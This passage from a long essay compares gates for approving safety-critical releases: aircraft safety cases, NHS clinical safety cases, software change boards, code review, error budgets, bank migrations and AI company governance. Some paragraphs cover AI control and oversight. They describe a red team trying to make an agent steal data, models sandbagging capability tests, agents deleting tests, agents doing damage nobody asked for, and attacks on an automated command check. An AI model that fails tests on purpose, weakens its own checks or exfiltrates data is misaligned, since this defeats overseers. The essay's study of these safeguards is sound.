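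Kelly made this defence conditional on having good critics. He thought organisations had learned to value people who could write a safety case but often overlooked the different skill of challenging one. Haddon-Cave similarly described a dozen faults in military safety cases but still called the cases "invaluable" when people used them properly.

The Nimrod case partly supports both sides. The safety case was written to document that the aircraft was safe, as Leveson would expect. But its list of hazards showed that H73 was visibly unfinished, so a critic who read it would have known where to start. The written argument made the fault easier to find, but nobody had a strong enough reason to look for it.

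*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets out a method in which the author of a safety case records "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and answers each one. This helps the author remember objections, but an author who wants to pass can still choose defeaters that are easy to answer. It would be safer to have someone else write the case against the system. A children's nurse asked to do this for the dosing software would probably start with the eleven prescriptions.

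### Bad arguments and empty reassurance

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues surveyed real safety cases for errors of reasoning and combined their findings with a survey of general fallacies. The result is a checklist for people who write or review safety cases. The errors on it include drawing conclusions from an unrepresentative sample, ignoring available evidence against a claim, treating a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety, and assuming that a system is safe because each of its parts is.

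The dosing example has at least two of these errors, because its sample contains few children and its second line rests on an absence of reported harm. A reviewer with the checklist could spot both without knowing much about medicine. The checklist would have helped less with the Nimrod's imaginary fire suppression system, because an argument that relied on that system could still be logical. Only someone who looked at the aircraft or its drawings would have known that the system did not exist.

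Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander described a broader problem in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017). They call safety work probatively blind if it makes people more confident without giving them matching knowledge about whether the system is safe. An honest, hard-working team can do such work. The work may be unable to reveal a danger, or the organisation may be unable to act on what it reveals.

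A calculation shows how much false confidence this can create. Suppose that 90 per cent of systems are safe and that every safe system gets a favourable safety case. If an approver believes that only 20 per cent of unsafe systems get one too, a favourable case should make her about 98 per cent confident that the system is safe. But if 95 per cent of unsafe systems actually get one, her confidence should be only 90.5 per cent, barely higher than before she read the case. The remaining risk is then more than four times the roughly 2 per cent she believes it to be.

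Rae and Alexander used past accidents to explain the idea, so their paper does not show how common the problem is. It does suggest asking, before any safety work begins, what result would lead the organisation to delay or change the system. For the Nimrod, a fire hazard left open should have been such a result, but the ministry team accepted the safety case anyway.

### Two safety cases for health software

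England's National Health Service (NHS) requires a second safety case to try to make up for the limits of the maker's view. A standard called DCB0129 requires the maker of a health IT system to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or other organisation that uses the system to do the same for its own setting. Each appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk, who approves its work.

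For the dosing software, the company's officer would be in much the same position as its product manager, although she would also have clinical knowledge and professional duties. She would depend on the engineers for facts about the code, and her employer would have promised the hospital a date. The hospital's officer would be better placed to notice that the tests included few children, because he would know which wards planned to use the software. He could also ask nurses how they enter weights and what they do when a dose looks wrong.

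The second safety case cannot fully make up for a poor first one. The hospital's officer probably could not examine the code, and his own managers might be waiting for the new system too. If he copied the company's hazard log into his own file, both documents would rest on a single analysis, much as the ministry and QinetiQ shared one. A second safety case helps most if he adds hazards from the wards and refuses to approve the system until the company answers them.

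### Safety cases for AI

Since 2024, researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to frontier AI. An aircraft's designers can usually explain how each part works, but nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. This makes an AI safety case harder to write and means it has to rely heavily on tests and on safeguards around the model.

Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues set out four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The simplest is that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, even if it tries or somebody asks it to. If it is able, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it. A developer without strong enough safeguards would have to argue that the model can be trusted not to try. The fourth relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust as advisers.

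The argument that a model is incapable of causing a given harm is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models improve. OpenAI could no longer make this argument about cyberattacks once it had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. Developers then have to depend on safeguards or on the model's character, which are harder to establish.

*Safety Case Template for Frontier AI: A Cyber Inability Argument* (2024), by Arthur Goemans, Marie Buhl and colleagues, shows how to lay out an inability argument. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, then chooses and runs test tasks that stand in for each one. It argues that a model that fails these tasks could not give dangerous help in reality. Kelly had found that older safety cases often left the link between evidence and claim unexplained. The template addresses this fault, and a critic can ask whether the test tasks are really easier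 than the attacks they represent. But if the developer leaves an attack off the list, the conclusion can be wrong even when every later step is sound. The argument also fails if the model did badly on the tests on purpose.

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, comes closer to what Leveson wanted. It describes an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to send out confidential data. One team tries as hard as it can to make the agent steal data despite the company's safeguards. The company must then support three claims: that the attacking team drew out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

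The main evidence in this safety case comes from people who succeed by breaking the safeguards, which is a good defence against confirmation bias. But the company chooses the attackers, how long they get and when to stop, and a weak team of attackers would make the safeguards look strong. The company could reduce this risk by hiring outsiders and agreeing beforehand how many successful thefts would block the system.

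*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues, addresses safety cases that go out of date. It proposes linking the claims to measurements that the developer keeps updating, so that a bad reading prompts a review of the claims that depend on it. A link like this between the Nimrod's safety case and its repair records would have shown within weeks that the estimate of one leak in a million flying hours was wrong. This method works only for dangers that leave frequent traces, and a model that would misbehave only in a rare and tempting situation might produce good readings for years.

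A safety case also becomes less certain as it depends on more claims. If it needs five claims to be true, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77 per cent. A reader who finds each claim convincing may not notice this. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a cyber inability argument and tried to quantify confidence in its claims. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped improve the case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

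AI companies, including Anthropic in its Risk Reports, have adopted parts of this work without committing to full safety cases. Even a company that adopted all of these methods could accept a weak case, because the methods improve the argument but do not determine who must be convinced by it.

It would help if a company barred anyone from signing a safety case while a hazard or defeater remained unanswered. Under such a rule, BAE Systems could not have handed over a case with 30 per cent of its hazards unclassified. But someone outside the team would also need to judge the answers. When the ministry team finally classified H73, it called the hazard tolerable.

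## Release approvals in software: boards, peer review and automated checks

A large bank changes its software tens of thousands of times a year, whereas a military aircraft's safety case rarely comes up for approval. Researchers who study software releases therefore have enough approvals and failures to compare kinds of gate and study whether it helps to have someone outside the team approve changes.

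Suppose one of the dosing engineers corrects how the software rounds children's doses. She edits a copy of the code and uploads her change to a review tool. The tool runs automated tests and shows her colleagues the lines she altered. They comment and she revises. Once the change has the approvals the team's rules require, the tool merges it into the main version of the code. The company then deploys that version, which means installing it where nurses will use it, perhaps on a few wards first. If something breaks, the engineers can go back to the previous version.

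A software change may need up to three kinds of approval. An automated check blocks the change if a test fails. It takes minutes and applies the same tests every time, but it finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for. CrowdStrike's validator missed a fault because it was built on the same mistaken assumption as the file it was checking. In peer review, a colleague reads the code and can ask why a line is there, but usually has the same deadline as the author. A change advisory board is a committee, mostly from outside the team, that approves changes before deployment. Its members may notice that two teams plan to alter connected systems on the same night. But they usually work from a written request, so most of what they know about the code comes from the team that wrote it.

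### Do boards prevent failures?

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Almost 1,000 of them responded to the survey for *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. DORA sorted their teams into four performance groups by how often they deployed, how long a change took to reach users, how many changes failed, and how quickly the team recovered. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

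In *Accelerate*, a book based on the same research programme, Forsgren, Humble and Kim similarly reported that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. They called it "worse than having no change approval process at all".

DORA explains this by saying that teams save up changes while they wait for approval, then release them together. Suppose each change has a 2 per cent chance of breaking something. A release of twenty changes then has a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one fault. The team makes the same number of mistakes whether it releases changes singly or together, but when a release of twenty fails, it has to work out which change caused the fault while users wait.

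The survey supports this explanation, but it can't show that boards cause poor performance. DORA points out that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so bad releases may lead to boards as well as result from them. The comparison of groups is also partly circular, because two of the four measures are about speed, and a board that meets once a week will slow a team down however many faults it catches. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. The same person reported both how the organisation approved changes and how well those changes went.

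DORA's measure of failure was also coarse. It sorted failure rates into six bands, the best of which ran from 0 to 15 per cent. If a board had cut a team's failure rate from 14 to 2 per cent, the team would have stayed in the same band.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, had more precise data because it used the firms' own records. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) covers more than a million changes from 2019 at 23 firms. Boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA said this raised questions about how well boards work as a check, and suggested that many act more like "flight control", which presumably means keeping changes from colliding. But a high approval rate can also mean that teams fix their changes before the board sees them.

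Major changes caused incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for all changes. Firms send boards the riskiest changes, so the higher rate doesn't show that boards did harm. Firms hurry emergency changes through some of the usual steps, yet only 1.5 per cent of them caused a new incident. The FCA noted that this figure may be too low, because staff might not open a new incident when a fix fails and the old one is still open.

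The FCA agreed with DORA that firms did better when they released smaller changes more often. Some of its other results give less support to critics of formal approval. Firms that had kept the same arrangements for governing changes for more than a year had fewer incidents. DORA studies DevOps, an approach in which the same people build and run the software. The FCA found slightly more failures at firms that did more of their work this way, but it thought its sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

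Neither source gives much reason to think that a board prevents ordinary failures, and DORA's advice to leave the review of individual changes to colleagues and automated checks is sensible for most changes. But neither source offers much evidence about rare disasters, such as TSB's failed move to a new banking system in 2018. A board that prevented one such disaster in ten years would be well worth having, but would hardly change the average failure rate. DORA still recommends that boards coordinate teams and advise on large decisions that trade speed against risk.

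### When a colleague's review finds faults

Peer review gives the decision to someone who can read the code, but it works only if that person reads it. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases from three large open-source projects, Qt, which programmers use to build applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release. They compared these counts with how colleagues had reviewed the component's changes before release, allowing for factors such as its size and earlier defects.

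The share of changes that had been reviewed helped to explain the defects in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, every change had been reviewed in 87 per cent of the defective components and 90 per cent of all components. Requiring a review for every change would therefore have made little difference to most of the defective components.

Reviewers' behaviour was more informative. Among components with a review for every change, McIntosh and colleagues looked for three signs of a weak review: only the author had approved the change, approval came faster than 200 lines an hour, or no colleague had commented. A lack of comments was associated with more defects in all three releases that had enough data. Self-approval was associated with more defects in one release, and hasty approval in another. In Qt 5.0, their model predicted up to five extra defects in a typical component if at least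 84 per cent of its changes had been approved only by their authors.

These are correlations from open-source projects, and a component that nobody discusses may be neglected in other ways too. Some of the least-discussed Qt code supported an older version, and the researchers suspected that the team was focusing on newer features. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), found that the reviewer's expertise in the code also mattered.

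Code could also avoid review altogether. Nine Qt serial-port components had many defects, and at most a tenth of the changes to each had been reviewed. Developers had built much of this code in an "incubation" area with looser rules, before the project adopted its review tool. Code labelled experimental was exempt from review, and its defects remained when it became part of the product.

Reviews easily turn into automatic approval because the tool usually requires only a click. The record is the same whether the reviewer read for an hour or ten seconds. At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes five hours to review, and few colleagues have that long to spare before a deadline. Smaller changes are a better remedy than requiring a comment on every change. A colleague can read 50 lines properly in fifteen minutes, whereas reviewers in a hurry would soon learn to meet a comment requirement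 by writing "looks good".

### Stopping releases when the error budget runs out

Google uses error budgets, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of a particular change. The organisation sets a reliability target for a service, and the budget is the amount of failure that the target allows. Over thirty days (43,200 minutes), a target of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of downtime, and a target of 99.99 per cent allows about four.

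*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an imaginary online game at Google. The policy sets an error budget of 1,000 failed requests per million over four weeks. If failures exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and commit to fixing the cause.

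In the earlier calculation, a team that bore only a tenth of the harm from a bad release had too little reason to stop. Under an error budget, a bad release can block the team's next few releases, so the team has more reason to test properly beforehand.

People can still override the rule. In Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles any dispute about how to count the errors or what the team must do. In a worked example from Google Cloud, one outage uses 70 per cent of a 30-day error budget, and everyday errors push the service over its limit. The site reliability engineers, who keep the service running, may treat it as back within its target and let releases continue if they judge that this kind of fault is rare enough or that the team has dealt with it. Google Cloud says the policy deliberately favours development speed.

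This leniency is practical, because if one bad day used up the whole month's budget, a strict rule would stop releases for a month. Google Cloud (2018) accepted that this might not be tolerable, and advised such a team to at least slow its releases drastically and spend the time on the causes. But if engineers can decide after each outage that the fault was rare, the budget may stop very few releases. It would help to have someone outside the team make that judgement, and to count how often faults are judged rare.

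Error budgets suit only failures that an organisation can tolerate, because they halt the releases that come after the harmful one. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* argues that perfect reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, but makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. The dosing company could allow its software to be unavailable for 43 minutes a month, while nurses use a printed chart, but it could not set a monthly allowance for wrong doses.

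### More code, the same reviewers

AI can now write code much faster than people can review it. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in early 2026 that agents were writing about half of the company's code, The Stack reported. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reported that 90 per cent of the nearly 5,000 people in DORA's latest survey were using AI.

In that survey, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), teams that used more AI released more changes, but their releases were less stable. The previous year, AI use was associated with both slower and less stable delivery. DORA suggests that teams have adapted to the higher speed before building the systems to manage it safely. The survey has the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, and AI tools have improved a great deal since people answered it in the summer of 2025.

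Rising output puts pressure on reviewers to read faster. If the six dosing engineers each write 1,000 lines a week, reviewing all of it at 200 lines an hour takes 30 hours, or five hours each. If AI triples their output, reviewing takes 90 hours, or 15 hours each. They could keep to five hours by reading 600 lines an hour, three times the speed that McIntosh and colleagues counted as hasty, and the company would still have a record of a review for every change.

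Another AI system could do some of the reviewing, since it doesn't run short of time. But it may share blind spots with the system that wrote the code, especially if the same company trained both. Agents have also sometimes weakened the checks on their own work, for example by deleting tests. A team that relies on automated checks should keep them where the agent cannot change them.

### Approving an agent's commands

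The most detailed evidence on people and AI systems as checkers is about the commands an agent runs while it works, such as deleting a file or uploading data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user to approve such commands one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may have disliked the approach rather than seen a danger, but they were clearly reading the plans.

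To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each command, stopped 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

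The testers had no real project to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. They caught only six commands that the automated check had missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. But the experiment involved only dangerous commands, so it cannot show how often the automated check would have blocked harmless ones.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check, the agent did serious damage that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker because users chose their method and may have chosen differently for different work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

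A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either started a session this way or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

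Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since business customers who used the automated check produced about 25 per cent more code changes. But it did have an outside group, Apollo Research, look for weaknesses. Apollo attacked the check, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo then tried again with some attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These attacks were deliberately hard, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

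The results are a strong reason not to ask people to approve dozens of small steps, but a much weaker reason to avoid human approval in general. A programmer who sees two requests a day, each for something that could destroy customers' data, is more likely to read both.

### Adding approvals after an outage

Amazon's response to a series of outages shows how companies may bring back human approval, though much of the story is disputed. In December 2025 a fault interrupted a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. The Stack reported that a senior employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon blamed badly configured access permissions, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

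In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which blocked checkout for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal document that first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents. According to the Financial Times, somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. NDTV reported that these measures were temporary and applied to about 335 systems that can directly affect customers.

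Several outlets went further, including TechRadar in *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. In its own statement, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. It said that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents and that only one had involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

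Both accounts could be largely right, because Amazon may have slowed down all changes to its most important systems without making a special rule for AI. That would be more sensible than a rule about AI-assisted code. Engineers could avoid such a rule by not mentioning the tool, and it would mean little once nearly all code involves AI. DORA warns that adding approvals after an outage usually makes things worse, but it also advises against treating all changes alike. Extra checks on 335 critical systems fit that advice better than extra checks on everything.

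Amazon introduced peer review after the December fault, but the value of that review depends on details the company did not give. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer. A colleague could well stop a bad request if they know the system and get only a few requests a week, but someone who gets fifty a day will probably approve nearly all of them.

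## Who signs, and what the signature costs them

A reviewer with time to read every request can still approve a release that she ought to refuse. The product manager who signed off the dosing software could have stopped it only if he had the authority to refuse and his bosses could not find someone else to sign. He also needed to see the evidence itself, not just the engineers' summary, and to know that he would not lose a bonus or a promotion for refusing. Finally, he needed to face a penalty for signing carelessly, because otherwise all the pressure on him was to approve.

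A signature can fail as a safeguard when the signer hasn't read the evidence, or when the people who know the evidence lack the authority to decide. QinetiQ could have checked the Nimrod's safety case but signed without reading the reports. Engineers who knew the evidence advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger, and their managers overruled them.

### TSB's move to a new computer system

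TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's system by the end of 2017. TSB expected to save £160 million a year, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*. SABIS, a Sabadell subsidiary, would build, test and run the new system.

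TSB made the main move of customer data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, after which it could not practically go back. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed and all 550 branches had trouble. Up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for several weeks, and the failure cost TSB £330 million (BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*). The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) records 225,492 complaints over the following year.

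TSB had put a lot of work into its gate. Each senior executive had to answer a grid of questions, store the supporting evidence in a shared data room, and sign a statement that his or her part of the bank was ready. The *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, describes the resulting 972-page memo. The memo recommended going ahead and included the executives' statements, along with opinions from the bank's risk and audit teams. The statements were identical, except that Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, added a paragraph about SABIS.

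The notice to Abarca himself, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), describes what that paragraph was based on. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors and considered four of them critical. On 4 April it asked the four for written confirmation that they were ready, and three replied within a day. Abarca had asked for "comfort" about the system's performance. On 5 April, with some tests unfinished, SABIS wrote to him that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The fourth subcontractor confirmed on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to commit the bank irrevocably to leaving Lloyds's system.

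These confirmations were partly forecasts, since all but one listed tasks or tests still to finish. SABIS did not pass the subcontractors' versions on to TSB at the time, and Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April, the day testing ended, he attested that SABIS was prepared and that it had told him it "will have performed" its obligations. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." When the board met the next day, SABIS's letter was in the data room but not in the directors' papers. The directors therefore relied on Abarca, who had relied on SABIS, which had relied in part on four suppliers' expectations.

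Abarca was also poorly placed to challenge SABIS, and TSB should not have relied on him for an independent opinion of it. He had been chief executive of its Spanish company before he joined TSB, and had developed the proposal for the move. At TSB he managed the programme, owned the risk that it would go wrong, supervised the supplier and then vouched for it. His background did give him knowledge that few others at the bank had, and the regulator found that he was instrumental in postponing the original date of November 2017.

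### What the directors did not know

The new system used two data centres that ran side by side, so one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use. A few weeks before the move, its technical staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. They saw this as a purely technical choice, so they made it informally, kept no record and did not tell the board. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks testing both would probably have found the fault that later cut customers off from online banking.

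TSB had also changed what the signatures meant. Its department heads were originally going to attest that tests had met their technical requirements. In February 2018 the bank decided that the IT department would attest to which requirements the tests had covered, while the other department heads would still sign off the requirements. Nobody appears to have pointed this out to the board, so a director who saw a full set of signatures could easily have thought each department had checked its own results.

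TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm concluded that neither the system nor SABIS had been ready, and that the directors knew of only about 800 of more than 2,000 defects. It also criticised the IT chief's "ill-judged" assessment of readiness (Williams, 2019, *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown*).

The board disagreed with parts of the report. TSB (2019) replied that the directors had considered a great deal of evidence, including nine successful rehearsals and partial moves, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. Paul Pester, the chief executive at the time, said he and the board would never have gone ahead if they had known that SABIS had tested only one data centre.

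This is a good defence on the missing test, because the directors could not question a decision that nobody had reported, but a poor one on the timetable. Slaughter and May pointed out that the directors never asked how TSB could be ready only four months late when some of the work was seven months behind. They could have asked that, and asked for the letter behind Abarca's paragraph, without knowing anything about data centres.

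Slaughter and May also found that the board had taken no independent advice on the project as a whole, while TSB said external experts had judged its governance rigorous. Both may be right. Consultants wrote more than 40 reports for TSB, but these covered particular plans, controls and pieces of code. A director could have read all of them without finding an outsider's opinion on whether to go ahead.

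### The fines

In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million, for a total of £48.65 million. TSB would have paid £69.5 million without a discount for settling, according to the Bank of England.

The following April, five years after the failure, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Britain introduced for banks in 2016. Banks must record what each senior manager is responsible for, and each manager must take "reasonable steps" to make sure that their part of the bank follows the rules. The regulator fined Abarca because he had relied too heavily on SABIS's letter and had not properly reassessed the supplier after earlier, smaller moves ran into trouble. The failure of the move alone did not make him liable. The regulator did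 not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

The regulator set the fine at 15 per cent of his previous tax year's income of about £777,000, then reduced it by 30 per cent because he settled. A fine of this size is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a manager thinks a launch has a 5 per cent chance of going badly wrong, and that regulators would fine the person who signed after one such failure in five. The expected fine is then about £800, and the harm to his bonus and reputation from announcing another delay could easily outweigh that. Years of investigation and a public notice naming him may worry him more than the fine.

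The regime did make it clear whom to question. TSB's documents named Abarca as responsible for the SABIS relationship, so the bank could not plausibly blame a committee.

### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot examine every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' engineers to sign off on much of the design for it. At Boeing, these engineers belong to a special unit, but the company still employs and pays them.

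In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The survey measured perceptions, not how often managers applied pressure. But engineers who expect reprisals may not use their authority to refuse, even if none would have followed.

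Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, faulty readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. According to the House committee, in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA learned of this, and none told the FAA.

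Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without making this clear to the FAA's own engineers, so they could not have assessed the change. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Public employees can therefore also lack information or be overruled by their superiors.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each person who joins a manufacturer's unit and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with members' work. Boeing also reorganised its unit so that ordinary managers had less control over members. In 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that the reorganisation made retaliation harder but not impossible, because managers could still influence members' pay and furlough ranking.

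In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because, it alleged, an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The FAA has nevertheless kept the system. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority until 2028 and let the company resume issuing some final safety certificates for finished aircraft, which it had stopped Boeing from doing for the 737 MAX in 2019.

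### The evidence on personal liability

The most direct evidence on the British regime is the Prudential Regulation Authority's own 2020 evaluation, in which about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This evidence is weak because few banks would want to tell their regulator that its rules don't work.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, offers a better test by examining banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws had begun to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after the change had less of his household's wealth at stake than one who married before it. Banks run by the better-protected men took more risks and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Having more to lose seems to have made these bankers more careful. But they stood to lose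 money if their banks did badly, however good their records looked, whereas a modern manager can often escape blame by showing he followed a sensible process.

Studies of auditors address more directly what a signature does. Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name, not just the firm's. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, 2013) found that auditors then qualified their reports more often and companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation, but audit fees also rose. *What's in a Name?* (Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues, 2019) found no clear improvement in quality when the United States began requiring firms to name the partner, without a personal signature. Signing may therefore matter more than being named, or the British improvement may have had other causes, such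 as the financial crisis.

Liability can also lead people to do work that protects only themselves. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty service members cannot sue over their treatment but their families can. The hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on inpatient care when the patient could not sue, and the researchers found no sign that this harmed patients. The lawsuits were against the government, not the doctors, so doctors who risked their own money might well have been even more defensive.

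I think the "reasonable steps" rule invites the same response. The regulator complained, among other things, that Abarca had not obtained "further formal assurance". A nervous successor could meet that complaint by collecting more letters from SABIS and adding them to the memo. The regulator also complained that he had not investigated or challenged what SABIS told him, and more letters are less likely to satisfy that. A regulator could encourage signers to investigate by asking them which test results they read themselves and what result would have made them refuse to sign. Answering the first question would almost certainly have made Abarca notice that he was relying on a two-week-old letter.

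### Who decides at the AI companies

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leaders can approve or reject that advice. A board committee oversees their decisions, and the board can reverse them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Altman's departure separates the committee from the executive who wants to launch, but the committee sees the decision after he or his colleagues have made it.

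The framework did not name the advisory group's members when OpenAI published it in April 2025. Without names, an outsider cannot tell how senior the advisers are or whether they also work on the products they review.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet laws in California and the European Union, added a requirement to document why OpenAI considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning fail. This gives later reviewers something specific to check. If SABIS had written that its confidence depended on a test of both data centres, somebody at TSB might have asked whether the test had taken place.

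In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. A machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) describes concern that this would dilute oversight as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Safety staff who work closer to the products may find problems sooner, but they may also end up reporting to a manager who has a launch date to meet, so it matters who now sets their pay and who can overrule them.

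Anthropic puts more of its process in writing. Under version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They must then promptly send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board therefore sees the objections as well as the conclusion, which TSB's directors did not. But it usually sees them only after the decision, unless the company is relying on comparisons with its rivals, which requires the board's approval.

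Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic has partly allowed for one person holding all these roles. Staff can report violations anonymously, and can choose to send a report to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one director must receive it. The company promises to protect people who report, gives the board quarterly updates, and will not use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also shares the full Risk Reports with most staff, so more people can notice a mistake.

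These channels are mainly for reporting broken rules. An employee who thinks the chief executive followed every step and still made a reckless decision has no violation to report. She can put her view in the feedback on the Risk Report, but the policy does not require the two signers to answer it. The annual outside review does not help her either, because it covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

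Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal committees. Its February 2025 framework listed three that might approve the response to a dangerous capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that had reached a critical capability could go on general release only after an appropriate body approved its safety case. Unlike OpenAI's advisers, a committee can require its approval before a launch. But a committee also spreads responsibility, and if any of three councils might be the right one, a team could go to the most sympathetic.

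None of these arrangements sets a personal penalty like the one Abarca faced. An executive who wrongly approves a model may lose his reputation or his job, but he also answers to investors for revenue, which a delay affects immediately.

### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

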